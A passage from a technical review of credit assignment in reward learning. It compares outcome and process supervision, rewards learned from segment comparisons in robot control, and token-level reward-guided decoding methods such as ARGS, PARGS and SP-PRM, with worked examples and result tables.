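*The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) also finds that the data needed grows exponentially, but it assumes that each later step blurs the difference between good and bad earlier states, leaving a fraction η of the signal. The signal from a step k steps before the end then shrinks like η^k. With η = 0.85, a signal strength of 0.2 and 10,000 labelled outcomes, a learner can judge only about the last 47 steps, and ten times as many outcomes would add only about 14 more. Sampling several continuations from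 the same point helps little if their outcomes are correlated, because with a correlation of ρ they provide at most as much information as 1/ρ independent ones. Emadi places this setting outside the theorem of Jia and colleagues because the concentrability coefficient grows exponentially with trajectory length.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026) studies a smaller gap, in training a verifier that reads a chain of reasoning and judges whether it reaches the right answer. According to Guo's theorem, for chains of n steps, training with outcome labels takes n/ln n times as many examples as training with step labels. That is about 6.7 times as many for 20 steps and 21.7 times as many for 100.

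This ratio assumes "chain non-redundancy", which means that two of the possible generators produce the same distribution of final answers but differ in some intermediate step. In Guo's construction, each generator makes errors twice as often at one hidden step and slightly less often elsewhere, so all generators have the same overall success rate. The weak step can therefore be identified from step labels but not from success rates. When the assumption fails, Guo finds that learning from either kind of label takes the same amount of data, up to a constant.

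Guo points out that a ratio of n/ln n does not contradict the theorem of Jia and colleagues, which permits polynomial factors. The exact ratio is uncertain, however, because the two error bounds Guo combines to obtain it differ, as printed, only by a logarithmic factor, which is not enough to give n/ln n.

In all these comparisons, the learner sees the intermediate steps but not their labels. Related theoretical work examines what a learner gains from seeing the steps at all. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) proves that, for suitably simple classes of generators, training on the full chain of steps removes any dependence on its length.

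### Completing trajectories to obtain step labels

Some developers of process reward models finish trajectories from intermediate points, so they don't have to infer step rewards from a fixed set of trajectory totals. Jia and colleagues prove that the advantage under any policy is a valid step reward, but that using the Q-value, the expected return after an action, can lead to the wrong policy.

For example, suppose action A guarantees a reward of 0.6. Action B leads to a state where a good second action earns 1 and a bad one earns 0. The policy used for the estimates takes A at the start and would choose the bad action after B.

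| Plan | True return | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then the only continuation | 0.6 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| B, then the good action | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | −0.6 + 1 = 0.4 |

The sum of Q-values is higher for A because it counts the same 0.6 twice. The sum of advantages equals the improvement over the original policy, so it is correctly higher for B, by 0.4.

### From ideal learners to trained networks

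Jia and colleagues suggest that any advantage of process supervision in practice probably comes from limitations of algorithms rather than a lack of information in outcome labels. Their theorem supports this for additive rewards and Markov data with good coverage per step. It gives much less support for language models, where coverage per step is no better than coverage per trajectory.

Even where the assumptions hold, the bounds apply to a learner that finds the best fit among candidates that include the true reward function. A neural network trained by gradient descent may not find that fit, and the bounds don't predict which of several equally good fits it will reach. The pessimistic methods also search over many reward functions at once, which Zhan and colleagues describe as computationally hard in general. Ordinary training instead produces one network and uses its scores as they are.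 For large models, the error bound can also be too loose to be informative with practical amounts of training data, because the complexity term is so large. Guo puts it at up to the order of a billion for a language model with 8 billion parameters.

The bounds do not apply to the usual reward model for text, no matter how good the coverage is, because its loss uses only the score at the end of the response, not a sum of step scores.

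## What happens in robot control when rewards learned from segments are read step by step?

In robot control, researchers can directly test step scores learned from segments by training a policy on them and counting how often it completes the task. Most of this work follows the procedure of Christiano and colleagues, who fit summed step scores to comparisons of segments and train the policy on the score of each step. They fit the scores and train the policy concurrently, so people keep judging new segments as the policy changes.

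The procedure works better than the ambiguous step scores might suggest. On eight simulated robotics tasks, policies trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched policies trained on the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons from a simulated labeller, they did slightly better than the policies trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to give positive scores to behaviour that usually comes before a high reward. Such scores credit the wrong steps, but they reach the policy earlier, which can help it learn.

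Comparing single time steps would have removed the mismatch, but on the robotics tasks it gave much worse results than comparing clips, and matching the clip results would have taken significantly more comparisons. The labels in this test came from the true reward, so human confusion can't explain the drop. People also had difficulty with very short clips because they needed time to understand the situation. For longer clips, judging time grew roughly in proportion to length. Longer clips were more helpful per comparison but less helpful per frame, so the aim was to use the shortest clips for which judging time was still roughly proportional to length.

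### A constant that the comparisons cannot detect

A constant added to every step score cancels out when two clips of equal length are compared, so this error doesn't change any prediction about clips. But if the policy can end an episode early or late, the constant acts as a reward or penalty for every further step, which can reverse the policy's behaviour.

In *PARENTING*, Frye and Feige (2019) describe a small grid where a robot has to reach a goal, and the shortest route pushes a box into a corner from which nobody can retrieve it. The true reward is 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for the irreversible damage and 0 otherwise. The last row and last column of this table extend their example.

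| Route | Steps | True total | Every step lowered by 1 | Every step raised by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the box into the corner | 5 | 0 | −5 | 5 |
| Take the safe route | 7 | 1 | −6 | 8 |
| Wander for 13 steps, then take the safe route | 20 | 1 | −19 | 21 |

A penalty of more than half a point per step makes the damaging shortcut the best route. If the robot instead receives any positive reward per step, wandering becomes worthwhile, and without a time limit it would never go to the goal. All these versions of the reward predict the same choices between clips of equal length.

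The usual fix is to pick the constant by convention. Christiano and colleagues shift the scores so that their mean is zero, and other groups squash the scores into a fixed range or penalise large network weights. Knox and colleagues object that the papers using these conventions don't discuss what the conventions assume about the task. For example, in a maze where every step gives a reward of -1 until the robot finds the exit, subtracting the mean leaves a reward of 0 everywhere, so the robot has no reason to leave. Another option is to tune the mean until the robot behaves well, but Frye and Feige point out that developers would have to repeat this for every task, and that trying bad values is itself unsafe exploration.

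Another fix is to make all episodes equally long, which Christiano and colleagues also did. In the original robotics tasks, an episode ended when the robot fell over, and they replaced that ending with a penalty that the network had to learn. They said they did this because an early ending reveals information about the task, but the change also makes the constant harmless. Knox and colleagues suspect that the ambiguity partly explains why fixed lengths are so common in this research. Fixing the length can change the task, though, because a robot that finishes early still has to act until time runs out.

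Knox and colleagues propose a third fix, which keeps the early endings. They set the reward after an ending to 0 and add clips that finish early, padded with these zero-reward steps. If one clip ends after one step and the other after three, adding a constant c to each step's reward before the ending raises the first total by c and the second by 3c, so people's choices can reveal the constant. This assumes that people regard the time after an ending as worth nothing, which may be wrong if finishing frees the robot for other useful work.

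Their experiment with human labels shows how much the results can depend on clips that finish early. Fifty people made 1,812 comparisons of three-step clips in which a delivery van crossed a grid of 100 cells. Scores were scaled so that 1 is optimal and 0 is as good as random driving. Learning from summed rewards came close to optimal with the full dataset, but scored −12.7 without the pairs containing clips that finish early.

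### Do people judge only the reward inside a clip?

A second method scored 0.999 in the same experiment, even without those clips. It keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but changes the assumption about what people compare. The sum of the rewards inside a clip, which Knox and colleagues call its partial return, doesn't account for where the clip starts and ends. Suppose the robot in the maze starts five steps from the exit, then takes two steps towards it in one clip and two steps away in another. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so partial return predicts a tie, although most people would surely prefer the first.

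Knox and colleagues propose that people judge regret, which measures how far a clip departs from the best possible behaviour. When actions have certain results,

regret = best return from the start − (reward in the clip + best return from the end).

The regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 for the clip that approaches the exit and −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 for the other. In general, a clip's regret is minus the sum of its actions' advantages under the optimal policy. Adding a constant to every step's reward can change which actions are best. When it does, it also changes how clips rank by regret, so the comparisons can reveal the added constant.

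Regret predicted people's choices in the delivery task better than partial return did, with an average loss of 0.57 against 0.62 (guessing gives 0.69). A more flexible model, with separate weights for the start, the rewards and the end, had a loss of 0.55. It gave the start only about half the weight that regret requires, so people's judgements fell between the two theories, though closer to regret. The participants had learned the rewards as dollar amounts before they began, and the task used a single grid with no randomness.

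The regret model also assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, object that a labeller may not know the optimal policy. They assume instead that people add up the reward in a clip and estimate how well the policy shown will do afterwards. Either wrong assumption makes results worse, but in simulations by Knox and colleagues, assuming regret when the labels followed partial return did more harm than assuming partial return when they followed regret.

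If people judge by regret, a network fitted to summed step scores learns to approximate the optimal advantage rather than a reward. The optimal advantage is 0 for the best action in each state and negative for any worse one. In the maze, a step towards the exit has an advantage of 0 and a step away has −2, while the true reward is −1 for both. Using the exact advantages as rewards would be harmless, because they differ from the true reward only by potential shaping.

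Shifting the scores to a mean of zero can break this. Suppose 60% of the recorded steps lead away from the exit. The mean advantage is then −1.2, and subtracting it gives 1.2 for a step towards the exit and −0.8 for a step away. A step away followed by a step back earns 0.4, so a policy that maximises the total will pace back and forth forever. A policy that takes the highest-scoring action in each state will still walk straight to the exit.

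### One learned advantage, used by segment and by step

Taranovic and colleagues treat the learned scores as advantages from the start. Their network learns from comparisons of summed scores, like the others, and a policy then learns to copy recorded actions, giving more weight to those with high scores. They compare two ways of setting the weights:

- by segment: every action in a segment gets the weight exp(A(segment) / λ), where A(segment) is the sum of its step scores
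- by step: each action gets the weight exp(A(state, action) / λ), from its own score

The number λ controls how strongly the policy favours high scores. A constant error in the step scores multiplies all the weights by the same factor in both versions, so it can't explain any difference between the two.

The main tests used ten simulated robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, such as opening a door or pushing a plate. The recordings came in equal numbers from four policies, ranging from poor to nearly perfect. A simulated labeller compared pairs of 64-step segments and preferred the one whose actions the best policy was more likely to take. The table gives the average success rates for the network that scores each state-action pair on its own and for the Transformer.

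| Comparisons | Network | Weights by segment | Weights by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | One pair at a time | 51% | 40% |
| 50 | Transformer | 52% | 44% |
| 500 | One pair at a time | 78% | 67% |
| 500 | Transformer | 78% | 63% |

The researchers then kept a Transformer trained on 64-step segments but computed the weights from shorter pieces. Success fell from 78.2% with 64 steps to 75.8% with 32, 69.9% with 16 and 64.3% with 8.

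They also checked whether the trained policies had learned which actions in a segment were good. For each segment, they compared the policy's action probabilities with those of the best policy, using a rank correlation that is 1 when the orders match and 0 when they are unrelated. The average was 0.22 for segment weights and 0.05 for step weights. Both are weak, and on the lever-pulling task the segment version did worse, at −0.26 against −0.10. Weighting by segment evidently produces better policies but recovers little of the ranking of individual actions.

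Weighting each action by its own score is also a fairly crude way to use step scores. Two earlier methods in the same evaluation, P-IQL and Preference Transformer, also read scores step by step but use them to train a value function. With 500 comparisons, they averaged 71% and 74%. Segment weights beat the better of the two by about 5 points, much less than the 11 to 15 points in the table. With 50 comparisons, the gap is less than 2 points.

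In a small human study, ten people from outside the research team each made 50 comparisons for each of two tasks. On the door-opening task, segment weights reached 86% with the simpler network and 82% with the Transformer, while the best earlier method reached 77%. On the button-pressing task, the figures were 56%, 57% and 55%, too close to tell the methods apart. The study didn't include step weights, so it supports using segment weights but doesn't test the explanation for their success.

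### Shifted inputs or misplaced credit?

Taranovic and colleagues blame a distribution shift, meaning that the network's inputs in use differ from those in training. This can't explain the results for the network that scores one state-action pair at a time, because its inputs have the same form in training and in use, and both versions of the policy learn from recorded steps. The loss of 11 points must come from the scores themselves. The comparisons constrain the sums of the scores but don't determine the individual values, and adding up 64 scores also averages out some of their errors.

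With the Transformer, both faults can occur. It learns to score each step in the context of a whole segment, so a single step is an unfamiliar input. If this unfamiliarity added much to the damage, the Transformer should lose more than the simpler network when the weights switch from segments to steps. It does lose more with 500 comparisons (15 points against 11), but it loses less with 50 (8 points against 11). The test with shrinking segments used only the Transformer, so it can't separate the effects of the two faults.

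Segment weights also suited the recordings. Each segment came from a single policy, so its actions tended to be of similar quality, and the segment's score was a good guide to each one. Taranovic and colleagues acknowledge that finer weights would be better for segments that mix good and bad actions. For example, if an arm reaches perfectly for a door handle and then fumbles the grip, segment weights make the policy copy both equally. The researchers expect single-step weights to do better on datasets made by adding random noise to an expert's individual actions, which some earlier studies used.

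They also suggest that the usual training of language models has the same mismatch, because the reward model learns from comparisons of responses while the policy is updated token by token. But standard implementations read the learned score only once, at the end of the response, so they don't have this mismatch.

### Using a demonstration to place the credit

If comparisons don't determine how credit is divided among steps, other data might help. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025) plotted the learned rewards along a segment in which a robot arm closes a box, in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The standard method gave almost the same score to every step, although the true reward varied widely. A Transformer's scores varied more but still differed substantially from the true reward.

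The loss pushes two segments apart less strongly once the preferred one is ahead, but it does not stop pushing, contrary to what the researchers argue. When the preferred segment's total is 3 higher, the push is about a tenth as strong as when the totals are equal. A simpler explanation is that the loss pushes equally on every step score in a segment.

Their remedy makes the push unequal. It requires at least one expert demonstration of the task. For each step in a labelled segment, the method finds the most similar state and action in the demonstration and measures the distance d between them. The step's weight is

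w = exp(−d / τ) / (sum of exp(−d / τ) over all steps in the segment),

where a small τ concentrates the weight on the closest matches. The segment's total is then the weighted sum of its step scores. With τ = 1 and three steps at distances of 0, 1 and 2, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the first step receives two thirds of the credit or blame.

With one demonstration and 200 comparisons, this method averaged 69% success over eight Meta-World tasks, compared with 42% for the standard method and 56% for the best of the other methods that learn from comparisons. The gains varied by task. On sweeping, success rose from 23% with the standard method to 75%, but on pulling a handle another method did better, with 65% to this method's 59%. The other methods had no demonstration, so part of the gain may come from having more information.

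The weights also assume that decisive steps resemble the demonstration, which can be false. If a labeller rejects a segment because the arm dropped an object, the step where it dropped the object probably looks nothing like the demonstration, so it receives little of the blame. The weights also leave the reward's additive constant undetermined. They sum to 1 in every segment, so adding a constant c to every step's reward raises every weighted total by c, and even comparisons of segments with different lengths can't reveal it.

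### Learning from segments without a reward model

A policy can also learn directly from comparisons, so there are no step scores to misread. Frye and Feige show a labeller two clips that start in the same state with different actions, then train the policy to favour the first action of the clip the labeller prefers. Training starts with one-step clips and moves on to longer ones, so the labeller can see benefits that arrive later. They tested this on small grids, with a program in place of the human labeller.

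The method of Assmus and colleagues accepts segments that start in different states and environments where the same action can have different results. It collects several judgements of each pair and uses the proportion favouring one segment to estimate the difference in quality, by inverting the Bradley-Terry formula. If 37 of 50 judgements favour segment A, the difference is log(37/13), or about 1.05. Training then makes the actions in A more likely in proportion to this number, but limits how far one update can go. All the actions in a segment get the same number, just as they get the same weight in the method of Taranovic and colleagues.

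In three simulated locomotion tasks, Assmus and colleagues compared the method with three others that also have no reward model. In the longest episodes, it beat all three in every task with at least one of the segment lengths they tried. The comparison doesn't show whether dropping the reward model is an improvement, because it included no method that has one.

The simulated labeller also had access to the reward that the policy went on to collect after each segment, which a person watching a short clip can't see. It gave 50 judgements per pair. With episodes of 1,000 steps and segments of 50, the set-up implies 4.5 million judgements in one training run, while Christiano and colleagues needed 700 comparisons for their robotics tasks. The researchers acknowledge that the method suits only settings where feedback is easy to obtain, such as from rules or another AI system.

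### How long should a segment be?

Results on the effect of segment length seem to conflict. Knox and colleagues varied segment length from 1 to 20 steps in 30 simulated grids and found that learning from summed rewards improved as segments grew. In the robot-arm tasks of Taranovic and colleagues, policies trained with step weights got sharply worse as the labelled segments grew from 1 step to about 16, and remained poor beyond that. Policies trained with segment weights were much more stable.

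Differences in design may explain this. Knox and colleagues kept the number of comparisons fixed, so longer segments also covered more steps. Their reward was a weighted sum of a few features that recurred all over the grid, so overlapping segments could determine the weights, and a planning algorithm then took all later rewards into account. Taranovic and colleagues kept the number of labelled steps roughly equal. Their networks could score states much more freely than a weighted sum could, and each step weight depended on a single score, so longer segments left more room for misplaced credit without adding data.

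Length matters even when nobody reads a step score. Assmus and colleagues consider a labeller who can watch N time steps in total, divided into segments of L steps. They bound the error in the estimated value of a policy, with probability 1 − δ, by

(1 / (1 − γ)) · √(L · log(2/δ) / N) + γ^(L−1) · ν.

Here γ is the discount rate, and ν is the largest mistake the labeller can make about what happens after a segment. Longer segments increase the first term because the same viewing time covers fewer of them, but they shrink the second because the labeller sees more of the outcome and guesses less. With γ = 0.9, N = 100,000, δ = 0.05 and ν = 1, the bound is about 1.06 for single steps, 0.38 for segments of 30 steps and 0.61 for segments of 100.

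The same pattern appeared in a simulated two-legged runner trained with six different labelling budgets. The best segment length increased with the budget, because a labeller who can watch more steps can still compare enough segments when each one is longer.

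## Can a reward model trained on whole responses guide generation token by token?

A reward model trained on whole responses can guide generation token by token, but less reliably than it ranks complete responses. Guided decoding uses the model's score for an unfinished response at every token, although the training loss used only scores for complete responses. In experiments, this guidance often improves summaries and dialogue, but it has made mathematical solutions worse.

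### How reward-guided decoding works

Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, keep both the language model and the reward model frozen. To write one token, their decoder does the following:

1. It takes the k most probable next tokens under the language model, with k = 10 in the main experiments.
2. It appends each candidate to the text so far and passes each extended text to the reward model.
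3. It multiplies each reward by a weight w and adds the candidate's log-probability.
4. It keeps the candidate with the highest total and starts again.

The mismatch occurs at step 2, where the reward model receives a partial response as if it were the whole answer. If the text so far is "You should store the" and a candidate is "medicine", the reward model receives "You should store the medicine". The k inputs differ only in their last token, so the choice depends on small differences between scores for unfamiliar inputs. Suppose two candidates have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Their log-probabilities differ by 0.41, so with w = 1.5, the value in the main experiments, a reward advantage of 0.28 makes the decoder choose the less likely token. A token that completes a sentence may gain such an advantage just because the result looks more like a finished answer.

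The main test used HH-RLHF, a collection of human comparisons of assistant responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. ARGS raised the average reward by 19.56% over greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. The same reward model guided the decoder and graded the results, so this figure shows only that ARGS raised the score it was optimizing. GPT-4 also compared responses to 300 prompts, and rated the ARGS response at least as good as the greedy one in 64.33% of cases and at least as good as one sampled from the most probable tokens in 54.33%. Both percentages count ties in favour of ARGS, so the second may not reflect an improvement.

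Raising the weight w increased the average reward up to a point, then lowered it. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a large weight favours short-term rewards over the whole response. The method is still a standard baseline. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026), for example, uses it for token-level comparison, with 25 candidates and weights of 0.5 or 1.

### Where token-level guidance falls short

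Xie and colleagues took pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, cut both to the same length and checked whether the reward model gave the preferred response's prefix the higher score. It did so for 57% of pairs at 5 tokens and 60% at 50 tokens, compared with 50% for random guessing.

These figures may be low because the reward model misjudges prefixes, or because the first few tokens don't reveal which response will turn out better. The researchers also had GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 judge the prefixes, as stand-ins for people. The two models' choices matched the final preference less than 45% of the time at 5 tokens and less than 65% at 50. Ties counted as misses, which may explain why agreement at 5 tokens was below chance. Strong general-purpose models evidently can't reliably pick the better response from five tokens either, so the reward model's 57% is weak evidence that it misjudges prefixes.

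A more direct test is to change how the reward model is trained and compare the resulting text. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* does this with PARGS, a version of the decoder whose reward model is also trained on prefixes. The table shows average rewards over 100 samples, with standard errors, as measured by a separate full-response reward model.

| Method | Summaries | Dialogue | General instructions |
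|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling without guidance | −0.11 ± 0.28 | −1.42 ± 0.21 | −0.18 ± 0.12 |
| ARGS | 1.57 ± 0.21 | −0.97 ± 0.19 | 0.01 ± 0.12 |
| PARGS, greedy choice | 2.06 ± 0.20 | −0.97 ± 0.18 | 0.21 ± 0.12 |
| PARGS, sampled choice | 2.36 ± 0.20 | −0.88 ± 0.19 | 0.21 ± 0.09 |
| Best of 10 complete responses | 2.20 ± 0.19 | 0.17 ± 0.18 | 1.15 ± 0.08 |
| PPO | 2.41 ± 0.23 | not tested | not tested |

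On summaries, ARGS recovered about two thirds of the gap between unguided sampling and PPO, which updates the language model itself, so its full-response scorer was useful on prefixes. PARGS closed almost all of the remaining gap. ARGS chooses tokens greedily, so the fairest comparison is with greedy PARGS, which reduces PARGS's lead from 0.79 to 0.49.

The other results are less clear. On dialogue, the greedy versions of PARGS and ARGS tied, and the small lead of sampled PARGS over ARGS was not statistically significant (p = 0.46). On general instructions, sampled PARGS had a modest lead (p = 0.04). Choosing among ten finished responses beat both token-level methods by a wide margin on these two tasks. The scorer graded full responses, which may favour that approach, but GPT-4 also judged the chosen responses better than those of PARGS in just over half of the comparisons.

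The paper also tests translation from English to German with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. Unguided greedy decoding scored 31.7, ARGS 29.4 and greedy PARGS 33.2. ARGS scored lower than unguided decoding, but each figure has an error of about 3.5, so the order could be due to chance.

The evidence of harm is stronger in mathematics. Xie and colleagues guided a 1-billion-parameter language model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They compared an ordinary full-response scorer with SP-PRM, their own scorer trained on prefixes.

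| How the scorer guides generation | Accuracy with full-response scorer | Accuracy with SP-PRM |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 54.0% | 54.0% |
| ARGS, one token at a time | 45.5% | 52.5% |
| Beam search, one token at a time | 54.5% | 57.0% |
| Beam search, 30 tokens at a time | 57.5% | 61.0% |
| Best of 16 complete responses | 63.5% | 65.5% |

ARGS lowered the model's accuracy by 8.5 points. It also lowered the average reward of the finished solutions, the score it was meant to raise, from −2.45 to −3.82. A model with 3 billion parameters showed the same pattern, and its accuracy fell from 61.5% to 55.0%. The scorer could judge complete solutions well enough to improve accuracy when it chose among 16 of them.

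Beam search also scored every token and didn't lower accuracy, so token-level scoring alone doesn't explain the drop. Beam search kept eight partial solutions at once, while ARGS kept only one. Keeping alternatives limits the damage from a wrong score, but it also takes more computation, so the rows don't isolate the effect of unit size.

### Where early scores predict final ones

*Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (Sun, Haider and colleagues, 2024) reports that partial scores are quite informative. The researchers generated 1,000 responses to one prompt, which asked how to hack into a bank account and steal money, and scored each response after 256 tokens and again when complete. The response with the highest final score, a refusal, scored 2.92 after 256 tokens and 8.19 when complete. One that began to explain how hackers work scored −1.88 and −0.50. Stopping every response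 that scored below this refusal at 256 tokens would have saved about 85.5% of the tokens and still returned the same response.

That cutoff is known only in hindsight, so their method drops a fixed share of the lowest-scoring candidates whenever the processor runs short of memory. It then picks the winner by the scores of complete responses, so a misleading partial score can eliminate a good candidate but can't affect the choice among the finished responses. On a single processor, the method reached rewards that ordinary selection among complete responses needed 16 to 32 processors to match.

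Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *InCo-DPO*, found a correlation of 0.81 between scores at 100 tokens and final scores. When they had a stronger model write the first few tokens of a response and a weaker model finish it, openings of fewer than ten tokens noticeably raised the final reward. The start of a response can therefore influence its quality, so an early score can carry real information about that quality.

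*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) describes a decoder based on this idea. For each block of 32 tokens, the decoder generates several candidates and keeps the one that gives the prefix the highest score. One schedule tries 64 candidates for the first block, then 32, 16 and 8. On 50 prompts, the correlation between partial and final scores rose from 0.51 after the first block to 0.97 after the third.

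The researchers call their scorers process reward models, but the one for dialogue is a general model trained on human preferences, so the mismatch applies here. They compared the block method with choosing among 30 complete responses, using the same number of generated tokens for each. GPT-4.1 judged how often each method's response beat an unguided one. On HH-RLHF, the block method had the higher win rate for all eight language models, averaged over three schedules that concentrate candidates on early blocks. For Llama-3.1-8B, its win rate was 78%, compared with 69% for choosing among complete responses.

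The researchers told GPT-4.1 to judge these responses only on harmlessness. The first sentence of an answer often shows whether it refuses or complies with a dangerous request, so this task favours scores given early in a response. For mathematics, the researchers used a scorer trained to find errors in intermediate steps, so their gains there are weak evidence about scorers trained on full responses.

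*TreeBoN* (2024) reports less favourable results for partial scores. It used a reward model trained on full responses to score responses to 100 prompts after each sentence, and the scores fluctuated strongly. A response with a low partial score could still finish with a very high one.

### Why 60% agreement and a correlation of 0.97 can both be true

The main measurements differ in what they compare and in how much of the response the scorer has seen.

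| Source | Prefix | Responses compared | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | 5 or 50 tokens | Two responses to the same prompt | Human preference for the full response | 57% or 60% agreement |
| Sun and colleagues | 256 tokens | 1,000 responses to one prompt | The scorer's own final score | Substantial correlation |
| Wang and colleagues | 100 tokens | Five responses to each prompt, with all prompts pooled | The scorer's own final score | Correlation of 0.81 |
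| Quamar and colleagues | 32 to 96 tokens | Responses to 50 prompts | The scorer's own final score | Correlation of 0.51 to 0.97 |

All four groups submitted the cut text as a new input, as if it were complete, instead of reading a score from the middle of a longer text. Since they all used the same method, it doesn't explain why their results differ. For a reward model that processes text from left to right, the two methods give the same score unless the input format adds an end-of-response marker. With such a marker, the model may also penalise the text for stopping too soon.

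The choice of target explains much more. Quamar and colleagues also report Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, of 0.42 after the first block. Ignoring ties, this means that the partial and final scores put about 71% of pairs in the same order. But the final scores themselves often disagree with people. The reward model of Khanov and colleagues, for example, matched human choices on 74.58% of complete HH-RLHF pairs. If the two kinds of error are independent, a partial score should match the human preference in about

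0.71 × 0.75 + 0.29 × 0.25 = 0.605

of pairs, or roughly 60%. This is a rough calculation because it combines different reward models, but it shows that the results needn't conflict.

Pooling prompts can make a correlation look more useful than it is. Some prompts get high partial and final scores for almost any response. Suppose differences between prompts contribute a variance of 4 to both scores, while differences between responses to the same prompt contribute a variance of 1 to each, uncorrelated between the two scores. The pooled correlation is then 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8, although the partial scores can't predict which response to a given prompt will get the highest final score. A good deal of the 0.81 correlation that Wang and colleagues report could come from this effect. Sun and colleagues avoid it by using one prompt, but they expect the strength of the relationship to vary between prompts.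 Quamar and colleagues don't specify whether they pooled prompts.

Some "partial" responses are already complete. Wang and colleagues note that responses shorter than 100 tokens have identical partial and final scores, and these points form a straight line in their plot. In Quamar and colleagues' experiments, responses had at most 128 tokens, so the third block ended at least three quarters of the way through. A correlation of 0.97 at that point provides little support for scoring a response after its first few words.

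These measurements all compare responses that may differ from the first word onwards, whereas ARGS compares prefixes that differ in one token. They also use text generated without guidance. A decoder that picks the highest of ten scores at every token will tend to pick tokens that the scorer overrates, and it can do so more than a hundred times in one response. A scorer can therefore be accurate enough to discard the worst half of a batch but too inaccurate to choose each token.

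### PARGS: giving prefixes the label of their response

The obvious remedy is to train the scorer on prefixes, but labels for prefixes are hard to collect because people find unfinished texts hard to compare. PARGS avoids new labels by giving each prefix the label of its full response. If people preferred response A to response B, training treats the first 20 tokens of A as better than the first 20 tokens of B, and likewise at other lengths. The loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

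A response can start well and finish badly, so many of these labels misjudge the prefixes, but they are still useful for predicting which response will win. If an opening belongs to the winning response in 70% of its comparisons with another opening, training pushes the gap between their scores towards log(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. More generally, Lemma 2 of *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* states that, with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, the gap between two prefix scores gives the exact probability that a response with the first prefix beats one with the second.

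The lemma promises too much, because the scorer has only one number for each prefix. Consider three openings:

- The steady opening always leads to a response worth 1.
- The risky opening leads to a response worth 3 or −1, with equal probability.
- The strong opening always leads to a response worth 3.

If people choose between full responses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, the steady and risky openings each win half of their comparisons with each other, so they should have equal scores. The strong opening should then beat both equally often, but it beats the steady one 88% of the time and the risky one 74%. No set of three scores can reproduce all these probabilities, however flexible the network is, so the trained scores can only approximate them.

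Even exact win probabilities wouldn't make the decoder behave like a model trained by reinforcement learning on whole responses. With a reward weight of 1, that training would ideally multiply each response's original probability by e^r, where r is its reward. The steady opening then gets a factor of e¹ ≈ 2.7, while the risky one gets the average of e³ and e⁻¹, about 10.2. The risky opening's factor is almost four times as large, whereas PARGS weights the two openings equally. Computing the correct factor for a real prefix would require summing over every possible continuation. The paper presents PARGS as a trade-off that avoids this computation.

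The amount of prefix data also matters. On summaries, PARGS reached a reward of 1.64 when it had as many prefix pairs as the dataset had full pairs, barely above the 1.57 of ARGS. With 1.5 times as many prefix pairs, it reached 2.32, and more data brought no clear gain. The summary scorer was an existing reward model trained for another epoch on prefixes, so some of the improvement may come from the extra training rather than the change of unit.

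### SP-PRM: filtering the inherited labels

Xie and colleagues worry that inherited labels teach a scorer to reward patterns that have little to do with quality. SP-PRM therefore checks each pair of prefixes with a larger reference reward model. It discards the pair if the reference model scores the losing response's prefix at least as high as the winner's. Otherwise, it weights the pair's loss by 1/H, where H is the entropy of the reference model's prediction, so pairs count more when the reference model is more confident. A gap of 0.2 between the reference model's two scores gives a weight of about 1.5, a gap of 2 gives 2.7, and a gap of 4 gives 11.

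SP-PRM uses a reference model trained on full responses to judge prefixes, which is the same mismatch it is meant to repair. In defense of this choice, the researchers report that such models agree with GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 about which prefix is better more than 65% of the time. That makes the reference model a fair judge of how good a prefix looks, but predicting how the response will end is a different task. The filter removes the examples in which the response that started better lost overall, so the remaining data exaggerates how often a promising start leads to a good answer.

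The filter helped in practice. The researchers tested three scorers on HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare the guided responses with unguided ones. The table shows how often guided responses from the smaller of their two language models won or tied.

| Scorer | ARGS | Beam search, 30 tokens at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Original full-response scorer | 56.3% | 68.0% |
| Trained on prefixes without the filter | 46.0% | 64.7% |
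| SP-PRM | 57.0% | 74.3% |

Training the scorer on inherited labels without the filter made it worse. The order was the same for the larger model in both columns. PARGS succeeded with unfiltered inherited labels, but most clearly on summaries. On HH-RLHF, greedy PARGS was no better than ARGS. Inherited labels may suit summaries because the opening of a summary is a better guide to its final quality than the opening of a conversational reply, though neither paper tests this.

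With ARGS, SP-PRM improved on the original scorer by less than a point for this model and less than three points for the larger one. On mathematics, SP-PRM recovered most of the accuracy lost with ARGS, but accuracy was still slightly lower than with no guidance. SP-PRM helped more when the decoder chose 30 tokens at a time.

### A consistency rule that rules out guidance

Xie and colleagues base their approach on a property they call score consistency. This property requires that if one complete response scores at least as high as another, each of its prefixes also scores at least as high as the other's prefix of the same length. According to their theorem, a decoder guided by a scorer with this property reaches the highest-scoring response, whether it chooses tokens or larger chunks.

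The rule is too strict. Take three responses of two tokens each, with these scores:

- ab scores 3.
- cd scores 2.
- ae scores 1.

Because ab beats cd, prefix a must score at least as high as prefix c. Because cd beats ae, c must score at least as high as a. The two prefixes must therefore tie, so the decoder may pick c, and then it can't reach the best response. The theorem's proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the best token always scores strictly higher than the others.

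The same conflict arises whenever either of two openings could lead to the better response, depending on how each continues. Almost any opening of a real answer can continue well or badly, so a strictly consistent scorer would give nearly all prefixes of the same length the same score, which provides no guidance for choosing between them.

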